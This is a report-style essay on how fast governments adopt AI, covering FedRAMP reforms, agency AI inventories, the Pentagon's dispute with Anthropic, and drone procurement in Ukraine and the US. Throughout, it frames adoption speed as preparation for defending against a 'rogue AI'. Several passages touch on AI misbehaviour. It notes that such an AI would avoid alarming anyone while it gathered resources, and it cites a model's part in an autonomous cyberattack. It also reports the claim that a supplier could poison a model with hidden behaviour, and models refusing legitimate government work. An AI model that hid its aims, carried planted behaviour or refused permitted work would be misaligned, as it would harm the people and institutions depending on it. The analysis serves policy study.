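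FedRAMP opened the low and moderate routes to the public on 31 August 2026, five months later than planned, partly because a 43-day government shutdown had delayed the pilot. The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification on 2 November. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counts seven Class A certifications by then, plus 12 at Class B and about 14 at Class C from the pilots, including ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products were in the process, including one from Anthropic. The quick route is still closed to the systems where a break-in would do the most damage, because FedRAMP does not expect to offer Class D as a normal option until early 2027.

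Even a reform meant to speed up purchasing took over 17 months to produce its first Class A certification, and OMB had ordered faster approvals the summer before the reform began. Suppliers face two sets of rules for now, because FedRAMP will accept new applications under the old process until June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

OMB's two memoranda of April 2025 tried to remove other obstacles. One told agencies to write a policy on generative AI and a strategy for removing barriers to its use. The other, on buying, asked for contract terms on data, privacy and supplier lock-in. GSA meanwhile began negotiating software prices for the whole government, rather than agency by agency, under a programme called OneGov. It also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try out AI. Biometric Update reports that GSA's contract language for USAi limits suppliers' access to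 what staff type into the chat.

Access has improved. More than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to an OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The figure doesn't show how much of this the memoranda and the OneGov deals caused. It also counts everyone who has a chatbot, including any who rarely open it.

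### What agencies report using AI for

Civilian agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI use cases each year. Across 11 agencies that GAO reviewed, the total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282. More than half of those 282 had not moved past a stated need, a purchase or early development. Across the whole government, Brookings found more than 3,600 use cases in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

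NASA accounts for a large share of the latest increase. It reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had mainly changed what it reported, not what it did. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth to about 50%, which is still fast. The number of use cases is also a poor measure of how much AI agencies use, because a chatbot for 10,000 people may count as one, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software, occasionally more than once.

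AI use is also concentrated in large agencies, which reported 76% of the use cases in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. Five of them reported more than half of all use cases. Large agencies averaged 211 use cases each, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies 5. Some of this gap is expected because small agencies do less. But a rogue AI trying to get into government systems could start with the agency that had the weakest defences, and small agencies have fewer people to spare for trying out new tools.

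Nearly 60% of the use cases with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Where agencies disclosed a use case's origin, contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed ones but only about half of those still in development. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building up their own skills, which would show first in newer projects, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to make it work at scale.

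The staffing figures make the first explanation hard to believe. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job listings the government posted after 2016 mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8% by 2024, when a hiring drive produced 318 AI listings. Then the second Trump administration cut the workforce, and new hires were among the easiest to dismiss because many were still on probation. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

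### Why Vaintrob expects the gap to grow

*The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI and could become unable to respond to the crises that AI causes. Lizka Vaintrob wrote it for the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, before most of these reforms. At the time, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did.

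She expects the gap to widen because the old causes of delay, such as low pay for technical staff and outdated computers, will persist. Officials also have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it fails. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next system, and they may get early access to it. AI agents may be especially hard to fit into government procedures.

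She also argues that if AI improves faster than linearly, a fixed lag in time will produce a growing gap in capability. Whether this is right depends on how one measures the gap. With a steady doubling time D, an agency with a fixed lag L is always behind by the same factor, 2^(L/D). But the difference in capability grows. If C(t) is the capability of the best AI at time t, the difference is

C(t) − C(t − L) = C(t) × (1 − 2^(−L/D))

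which doubles every D months. If what matters is the ratio, as it might in a contest between two hackers, the agency's position gets worse only if its lag lengthens or AI progress speeds up. Most of Vaintrob's other reasons are reasons to expect a longer lag, so her conclusion does not depend on this one.

Slow adoption of AI by government could increase the risk from rogue AI by weakening regulation as well as defence. Vaintrob fears that without better tools for checking compliance, AI companies and AI systems will take increasingly consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. She thinks that if the government leaves AI companies to regulate themselves, one of them is more likely to release a model nobody can control. Agencies need to prepare before such a crisis, because hiring, vetting and training people takes time even when the purchase is quick. She accepts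 that bad judgement and political polarisation could ruin the government's response however good its tools were.

Vaintrob asks people to plan for two possible outcomes of slow adoption. In the first, which she calls state capacity collapse, the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective, so others would have to do some of its work. She suggests creating independent auditors that could stand in for federal regulators, setting up institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and working directly with AI companies on their safety rules.

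In the second scenario, agencies delay for years, then rush to adopt AI because of a crisis or a change in political priorities. They skip tests, have little in-house expertise, and must bargain with a few suppliers that are far ahead of them. The models are also more capable by then, and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly. Vaintrob proposes standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, along with tools and testing systems prepared in advance by outsiders. These would shorten adoption lag when it mattered most, and would cost little if the crisis never came.

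To avoid both outcomes, she wants agencies to adopt AI steadily now. Her proposals include buying products the government has already vetted more quickly, letting agencies reuse each other's approvals, and paying technical staff better. She would give priority to agencies such as CISA, NIST and the Treasury, and make sure they could get frontier models in an emergency. She also wants backup systems, and staff who can take over if the AI fails. Safeguards should be easy to follow, since agencies under pressure will drop the burdensome ones.

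The government has since followed part of her advice. FedRAMP is faster and chatbots are common, so agencies are probably less far behind in access to models than she feared. But she put at least as much weight on expertise, and the government now has less of it than it did then.

### The case against haste

Critics of fast adoption worry that the government will come to depend on its suppliers and that legal checks on its power will weaken. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, lists growing institutional dependence as a systemic risk of AI and warns against "uncritical acceleration driven by procurement or political pressure". Xavier also argues that a public body cannot shift its responsibility onto a vendor. The article proposes a framework and contains no tests, but the federal record gives some support to the worry.

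An agency can come to depend on an AI supplier without ever deciding to. If it automates its claims processing and the people who knew how to do the work by hand retire, after a few years it can't go back. The supplier can then raise its price or change the model. A dispute over terms, like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, could leave the agency without a system it needs every day. If the agency also regulates AI companies, it may hesitate to be strict with the one it relies on.

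The legal concern is clearest where AI affects individuals. If an AI system recommends denying someone a benefit, the agency may be unable to trace how it reached that result, as an administrator could with an ordinary database, and this makes the decision hard to appeal. Brookings cites failed systems in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological harm, and the Dutch case helped bring down the government.

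US safeguards for high-impact AI are weak in practice. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that the Office of Management and Budget required. Agencies had until April 2026 to make these systems comply with minimum risk practices or stop using them. Around the deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from particular systems. The label applies only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies interpret this differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated systems that fell short of that standard as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the label on similar ones. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI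 was part of the decision at all.

Some of the delay in purchasing also protects people. Review under the Paperwork Reduction Act takes months partly because it gives the public notice and a chance to comment. An agency that skipped this step would learn from its users sooner, but the public would lose the chance to object beforehand.

Vaintrob agrees with much of this. She warns that whoever controls the government's AI could use it to subvert democratic processes, and that hasty deployment could let in systems that escape human control. But she argues that delay now makes a worse rush more likely later, when the models are more powerful and the government has less bargaining power. Her argument is persuasive if early adoption teaches agencies to be careful, but early adoption might also make them complacent. Vaintrob concedes that even steady adoption could lead officials to want more automation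 than the government can handle.

Faster approval can make agencies less dependent on particular suppliers. When certification takes three years and requires a sponsor, few suppliers will seek it, and agencies have to buy from those that do. If a hundred products were certified, an agency would have alternatives.

The case for speed is also much stronger for some uses than for others. Xavier proposes sorting uses by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether a mistake can be reversed. By that standard, agencies could quickly approve a tool that flags suspicious log entries for a person to check, while one that decides disability claims should wait. Defenders against a rogue AI would need the first kind of tool more, so the government could shorten the most dangerous delays while keeping the checks that protect claimants.

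A security tool still needs access to the network it protects, which is the same access a rogue AI would seek. FedRAMP assesses whether a cloud service is secure, not whether the model inside it has aims of its own. GPT-5.6 reached government users only weeks after one of its models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. Agencies need staff who can test such a model before deciding whether to trust it with agency logs, and few have them.

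## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over trust and terms of use

An institution can also lose an AI model after buying and approving it. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because the two sides could not agree on who should decide how the military uses it. Pentagon officials had already given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. They had approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million the next month.

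### A target of 30 days

The dispute reached a crisis just as the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI much faster. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and to make this a primary criterion for purchases. At the rounded doubling time of four months, a 30-day lag leaves an institution behind by a factor of only about 1.2. The department had set speed targets before, including in its Replicator drone programme.

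Hegseth also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he told programme managers to build systems whose parts they could replace quickly. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the same memo, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Most Pentagon staff get their AI through GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million military and civilian personnel. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million people had used it, MeriTalk reports, though that figure includes anyone who tried it once.

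New suppliers took longer. About two months after the launch, the Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that it would add ChatGPT. The military version arrived more than six months later, on 31 August, the same day as xAI's Grok. The 30-day target is for new models rather than new suppliers, and no published figures show how often the department meets it.

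### How contract talks ended in a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way but refused to let a supplier write the limits into a contract.

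On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the government usually gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

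Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for this order. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

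### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and both bans on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond. She also held that the law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

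The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. As Krumins and Ligon (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

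On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government business.

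### Whom to trust with a black box

Michael set out the government's rationale in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim. Once Anthropic has handed over a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Updating Claude requires installing a new model, which the Pentagon tests first.

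The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, a claim that is harder to dismiss. Nobody can yet inspect a model and rule out hidden behaviour, and a supplier in a bitter dispute with its customer has more of a motive to plant some. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining question was whether to trust Anthropic. Lin saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had argued its case openly for months, and the government gave her no evidence that the government's own tests would miss a planted flaw.

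*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a simpler argument for the Pentagon, one that does not assume sabotage. It objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two rules if officials phoned for permission when they needed one. No commander would want to plan an operation that depended on such a call. Models also refuse legitimate work. In 2025, Claude's commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem, and AI safeguards hindered defenders during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The two restrictions in dispute were different, however, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

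Anthropic's main argument, which Amodei made to the Pentagon, was that Claude could not yet be relied on to fight autonomously, where a mistake could kill people. He also said that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. A developer often knows better than its customers how its model fails, so its refusal to allow a use can be a useful warning. It is less clear why a company should decide which lawful forms of surveillance are acceptable, since voters can't remove its executives.

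Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could switch to other suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government was free not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memo had never raised the problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already allow for it. If she is right, the Pentagon could have switched to suppliers that accepted its terms and avoided both the designation and most of the disruption that followed.

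### Who lost access and for how long

Civilian agencies cut off access within days. On 27 February, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury, VA and the Department of Homeland Security followed within about a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Lin's order of 26 March allowed agencies to use Claude again, but there is no public count of how many did, or of the work left undone in the meantime.

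Contractors reacted to the announcement before they knew what the law required. Trade associations told the court about cancelled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray". One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

The armed forces kept Claude the longest because they depended on it the most. It was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses classified data and suggests targets. McNamee, citing sources quoted in the Washington Post, writes that the military kept using Claude in Maven during the war in Iran while it waited for a replacement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start the transition.

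The Pentagon's own deadline for removing Claude was the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said Maven had switched "months ago" but about 10% of the classified work still had to move (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The switch therefore took about seven months, during which the frontier advanced by a factor of about 3.4 at the rounded doubling time. Any units that stayed on the same version of Claude throughout could have fallen that far behind, but the Pentagon has not said which versions they used.

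There was at least one exception besides the phase-out. In April, news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence, and that NASA had too. The government did not explain to the court why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

There is little evidence on how well the replacements work. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it, so he was not a neutral judge. The Pentagon has published no comparison of accuracy or speed before and after the switch, and it declined to discuss the details with Scientific American. A researcher quoted in the magazine worries that staff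 will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expects the heaviest users to suffer most because they had built the most around Claude.

An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is one person's account, and the official blamed the platform rather than the models on it. Staff could not connect GenAI.mil to their inboxes or to other software, and the official could not build agents there. In June, however, the Department of War (2026) had said that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. Perhaps those agents are much simpler than the ones the official wanted. Either way, a department could meet its 30-day target and still get little from the models.

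### Whether more suppliers would solve the problem

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. He pointed out that the leading developer changes from month to month, so a buyer with one supplier can fall behind even without a dispute. Having alternatives helped the Pentagon, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic and the armed forces had somewhere to move their work.

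But the Pentagon may lose all its alternative suppliers at once. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI still reached an agreement, with safeguards that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. In another dispute, over a use that frightened all the leading developers, every supplier might refuse. The Pentagon could then use an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw, but it might be months behind the leading models.

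The designation may make suppliers harder to find. Seventeen former US officials warned that the appeals ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to an October article by Vincent. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry group CCIA similarly complains about uncertainty. A company that fears the same treatment could avoid military work, or accept the contract and keep quiet about its model's weaknesses. Keeping quiet would be worse for an institution trying to defend itself with that model. So far the only evidence for either reaction is what companies and officials say they fear, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have all expanded their work with the Pentagon.

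Contracts with several suppliers also don't make up for excluding one whose model has a capability the others lack. The interest in Mythos suggests officials thought Anthropic had such a model. If an excluded developer is three months ahead in finding software flaws, the institution stays three months behind at that task, however many other contracts it has signed.

Replacing a model takes time even when the replacement is already on sale. If the Pentagon discovered that a model inside Maven was a rogue AI, it could presumably switch the model off in a day, as civilian agencies did with Claude, but its analysts would have to work without it until engineers had connected and tested another. To avoid that, the Pentagon would have to keep a second model running in the same system, with staff who regularly use it. Hegseth's order to make parts replaceable is a step toward this, but the seven-month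 switch suggests that many of the department's systems were not yet built that way in 2026.

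## Drone purchasing in Ukraine and the United States

War can make an institution buy new technology much faster than it does in peacetime. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine rebuilt the way its army buys drones, and by late 2025 a unit at the front could often get a drone about ten days after ordering it. In August 2023 the US military launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones within two years, but it seems to have delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The comparison gives some idea of how much adoption lag an institution can remove once it feels threatened, although the two countries also differed in other ways.

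### How a Ukrainian unit gets a drone

The Ukrainian government launched Brave1, a platform for companies that develop military technology, on 26 April 2023, according to UNITED24 Media's *Brave1 Market lets Ukrainian troops trade combat points for unmanned ground vehicles*. Two years later it added an online marketplace. Brave1 explained that soldiers often did not know about useful products already on sale, so some of the lag came from a lack of information rather than a lack of money or approval.

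Since August 2025, units have also been able to buy equipment with points. According to Digital State's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, a unit earns points for hits on enemy targets once the army confirms them in DELTA, its battlefield software. The unit then orders a drone or electronic warfare equipment directly from the manufacturer, and the state pays and handles delivery. No central office has to approve the unit's choice. Units can now choose from more than 800 products and also earn points for reconnaissance, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

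Units that choose useless equipment earn fewer points, so they can soon buy less of it. But a unit in a badly exposed part of the front might earn few points when it needs equipment most. A similar scheme would be hard to run for defence against a rogue AI, because a security team that stops an attack early may have no countable results to earn points for.

Manufacturers hear directly from users. Euromaidan Press reports that a unit can now specify a drone by more than 17 characteristics, such as its camera and type of communication link, and have manufacturers compete to build it. The state will pay manufacturers up to 70% in advance so they can expand production, according to Ukrinform's *DM Fedorov*.

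### Ten days, after three and a half years

The first unit to use its points, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, waited six days for delivery. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov*, a statement quoting the minister, gives an average of ten days. It says units ordered 240,000 drones in the first six months, but says only that "more than half" of the equipment had arrived. If orders had come in evenly and each had taken ten days, about 95% would have arrived. Orders may have surged near the end, or the average may cover only completed deliveries. Fedorov gave a range of 10 to 20 days in UNN's *Amazon for war*.

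The growth in volume is easier to believe. Observers estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). More recently, Forces News' *Inside the military marketplace helping Ukraine to replenish its frontline more quickly* put production at around four million a year, or over 300,000 a month. The second figure is roughly thirty times the first, though one measures use and the other production.

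Ukraine had to buy drones quickly because they soon became ineffective. Clark, Patt and Crone report that electromagnetic warfare (which includes jamming a drone's radio link), communication networks, flight profiles and payloads all change within weeks on the Ukrainian front. A drone that took a year to buy might be useless by the time it arrived. Clark, Patt and Crone conclude that a force that adapts faster can defeat one with better equipment. Software has to change as quickly as hardware. T.S. Allen, a former US Army officer who worked on Ukrainian issues, says in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that Ukrainians sent out software updates in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically took months or years.

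If a bank got new AI models within ten days of release, it would be only about 6% behind the frontier at the rounded doubling time of four months. But Ukraine needed three and a half years to build the purchasing system that got it to ten days, even though it was fighting for its survival. A peacetime government could have copied such a system from an online shop. Brave1 opened 14 months after the invasion, the marketplace after 38, and the points scheme after about 42. Units had plenty of drones before then, and much of the improvisation worked.

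### What Replicator promised and delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. She wanted to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Pentagon expected to spend about $1 billion over two years.

The Replicator programme started quickly. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and Sherman, explains that establishing what commanders need and selecting systems to meet that need can take one to two years, because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's staff brought the offices together on a secure call and chose the first systems in under four months. Troops received the first deliveries about nine months after the programme was announced.

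After that, progress is hard to follow. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator until the summer of 2025, says his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract by the time he left. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop current numbers for *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The DOD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) has no public version. Hicks and Sherman write that the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they do not know whether it met its goal. So there was probably a large shortfall at the deadline, but it may have shrunk a lot over the following months as factories filled their orders.

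Some of the delay came from Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people involved, who gave other reasons: some suppliers had only prototypes, the armed services disliked the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, and, according to one former official, the new Trump administration gave the programme "an extremely low priority". Most of these people were blaming somebody else, so it's hard to know how much weight each reason deserves. Auditors found a more basic problem, which was that the unit had not set the goals it would need to measure its own success (Defense Daily, *DIU Lacks Performance Goals For Scaling Commercial Technology, GAO Says*).

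Even so, Replicator helped some of the troops who got its drones. Allen describes a brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over, and who a year later counted them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing the drones' faults. Allen thinks ground forces probably need ten times what Replicator delivered.

### The same Pentagon in wartime

The United States has different laws from Ukraine and a much larger bureaucracy, so it helps to compare Replicator with the Pentagon's own wartime purchasing. During the Iraq war, roadside bombs were killing soldiers in lightly protected Humvees. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, ordered an urgent programme to buy thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, although he recalled that no senior official supported him. The Pentagon eventually deployed tens of thousands of the vehicles, and casualties among soldiers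 riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees.

Hicks and Sherman call this an exception. The programme had an almost unlimited budget and used only proven technology, and its manager doubted that others could repeat it. It also came late, as American troops had been in Iraq for more than three years when Gates took office.

Drone purchases sped up again in 2026. The new Drone Dominance Program ordered about 30,000 drones after its first competition and planned to buy another 60,000 after its second, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The drones also improved. Only 24% of those in the first competition flew 10 kilometres, but all 11 models that officials tested at long range in the second, some months later, reached 15 kilometres.

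The command responsible for the Middle East, where US forces were facing Iranian drones, received over 25,000 systems in 2026. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 were for defence against drones and about 1,300 were attack drones. The threat may explain the speed of these deliveries, but Congress had also provided far more money by then, and Hicks and Sherman believe Replicator laid the groundwork. The wider purchasing system has not caught up, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

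### Horowitz on money and organisation

A theory from the political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book helps to explain why the richer military was slower. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a state adopting a military innovation needs both enough money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. A rich state may therefore fail to adopt something cheap if its organisation cannot make those changes.

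Small drones are cheap by military standards, but armed forces have to change a lot to use them well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that drone warfare in Ukraine is a revolution in military affairs, which forces lasting changes in how armed forces organise themselves. Ukraine let individual units choose their own weapons, which few armies would do in peacetime. The United States had the money for its Replicator drone programme but struggled to move it between accounts, and the military services had other priorities. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator, thought the Pentagon's trouble with innovation came much more from its culture than from its budget or legal powers. Ruzic (2026) similarly finds in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological.

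Horowitz was a Pentagon official in 2023 and had a chance to act on his own theory. Hicks and Sherman credit his team's analysis with helping to shape the "multiple thousands" target. The team examined whether enough systems were technically ready and concluded that they were. If Horowitz's book is right, technical readiness was the easier of the two conditions to meet.

The theory suggests that a threat speeds up adoption mainly by making people willing to reorganise. This would also apply to many AI tools, which are cheap to license but, like the electric motor, need changes in how people work. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz shares Vaintrob's fear that the American government will lag behind the country's AI companies.

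A weakness of the theory is that the capacity to reorganise is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a measure of their flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better one. Without an agreed measure, it is easy to call the Pentagon rigid after Replicator, but much harder to predict which hospitals or grid operators would adapt in a crisis.

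### Whether a rogue AI would cause the same alarm

Ukraine's experience is only partly encouraging. Ukrainians built some of their drones in garages, while the Pentagon was trying to avoid the Chinese companies that dominated the market for small drones and their parts. An army can also tolerate a drone that fails, but buying a network security tool as hastily would be much riskier.

Russia also has to train soldiers and build factories, so it needs weeks to respond to a Ukrainian change. A rogue AI might change its methods in an afternoon. Even a ten-day delivery would then be too slow, and defenders would have to rely on whatever they already had.

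The most important difference between Ukraine's situation and one involving a rogue AI is that everybody in Ukraine knew there was a war. A rogue AI that needed time to gather money or computing power would have good reason to avoid alarming anyone, and institutions might see only ordinary fraud or a few unexplained faults. The American Replicator programme may be a better guide to how institutions would prepare. American officials took the threat seriously, but it lay in the future, and the programme had to compete with the Pentagon's other priorities.

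The best reply is that smaller incidents could raise the alarm before a rogue AI did anything catastrophic. An AI might try something too early or be careless, and some people already see the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as such a warning. Institutions do learn from harm short of disaster, including harm to others. Replicator drew on lessons from Ukraine, and in September 2024 the Pentagon made defence against drones the programme's second goal, partly because of attacks in the Middle East and drones flying over American bases.

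This reply is plausible, but the same cases show that institutions can respond weakly to a warning. After choosing that second goal, the Pentagon took more than 15 months to announce the first purchase. Ukraine had an even clearer warning, because it had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, but it did not create Brave1 until more than a year after the full-scale invasion began. An AI incident would probably be more ambiguous than either of these warnings. People could blame it on a faulty test or a careless company, and might be satisfied once that one fault was fixed. The AI systems that got caught might also be the clumsy ones, which would reveal little about how a more careful system would behave.

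A warning also has to come early enough for governments to respond. Suppose an AI incident alarmed governments as much as the invasion alarmed Ukraine, and they took 14 months to set up something like Brave1. At the rounded doubling time, the best models would by then have time horizons about 11 times as long as at the time of the incident. Governments could save most of those months by setting up the marketplace and agreeing on emergency purchasing rules beforehand, which costs far less than buying the tools.

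## Experiments on people working with AI

An institution that has a current model and permission to use it may still get much less out of the model than it is capable of. Somebody has to ask the right question and decide whether to act on the answer. Researchers measure this loss by comparing how well people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI score on the same task.

Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with an AI than without it, and synergy only when the combination also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation would satisfy most employers, but an institution facing a rogue AI also needs to know how much its people improve or worsen its own AI's results, because a rogue AI has no human partner who might misjudge its answers.

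### The first large comparison

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

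People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI working alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed better (g = 0.19), though there were only 34 such results and the true gain could be zero.

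It mattered more who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks and shows both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
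| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it do not.

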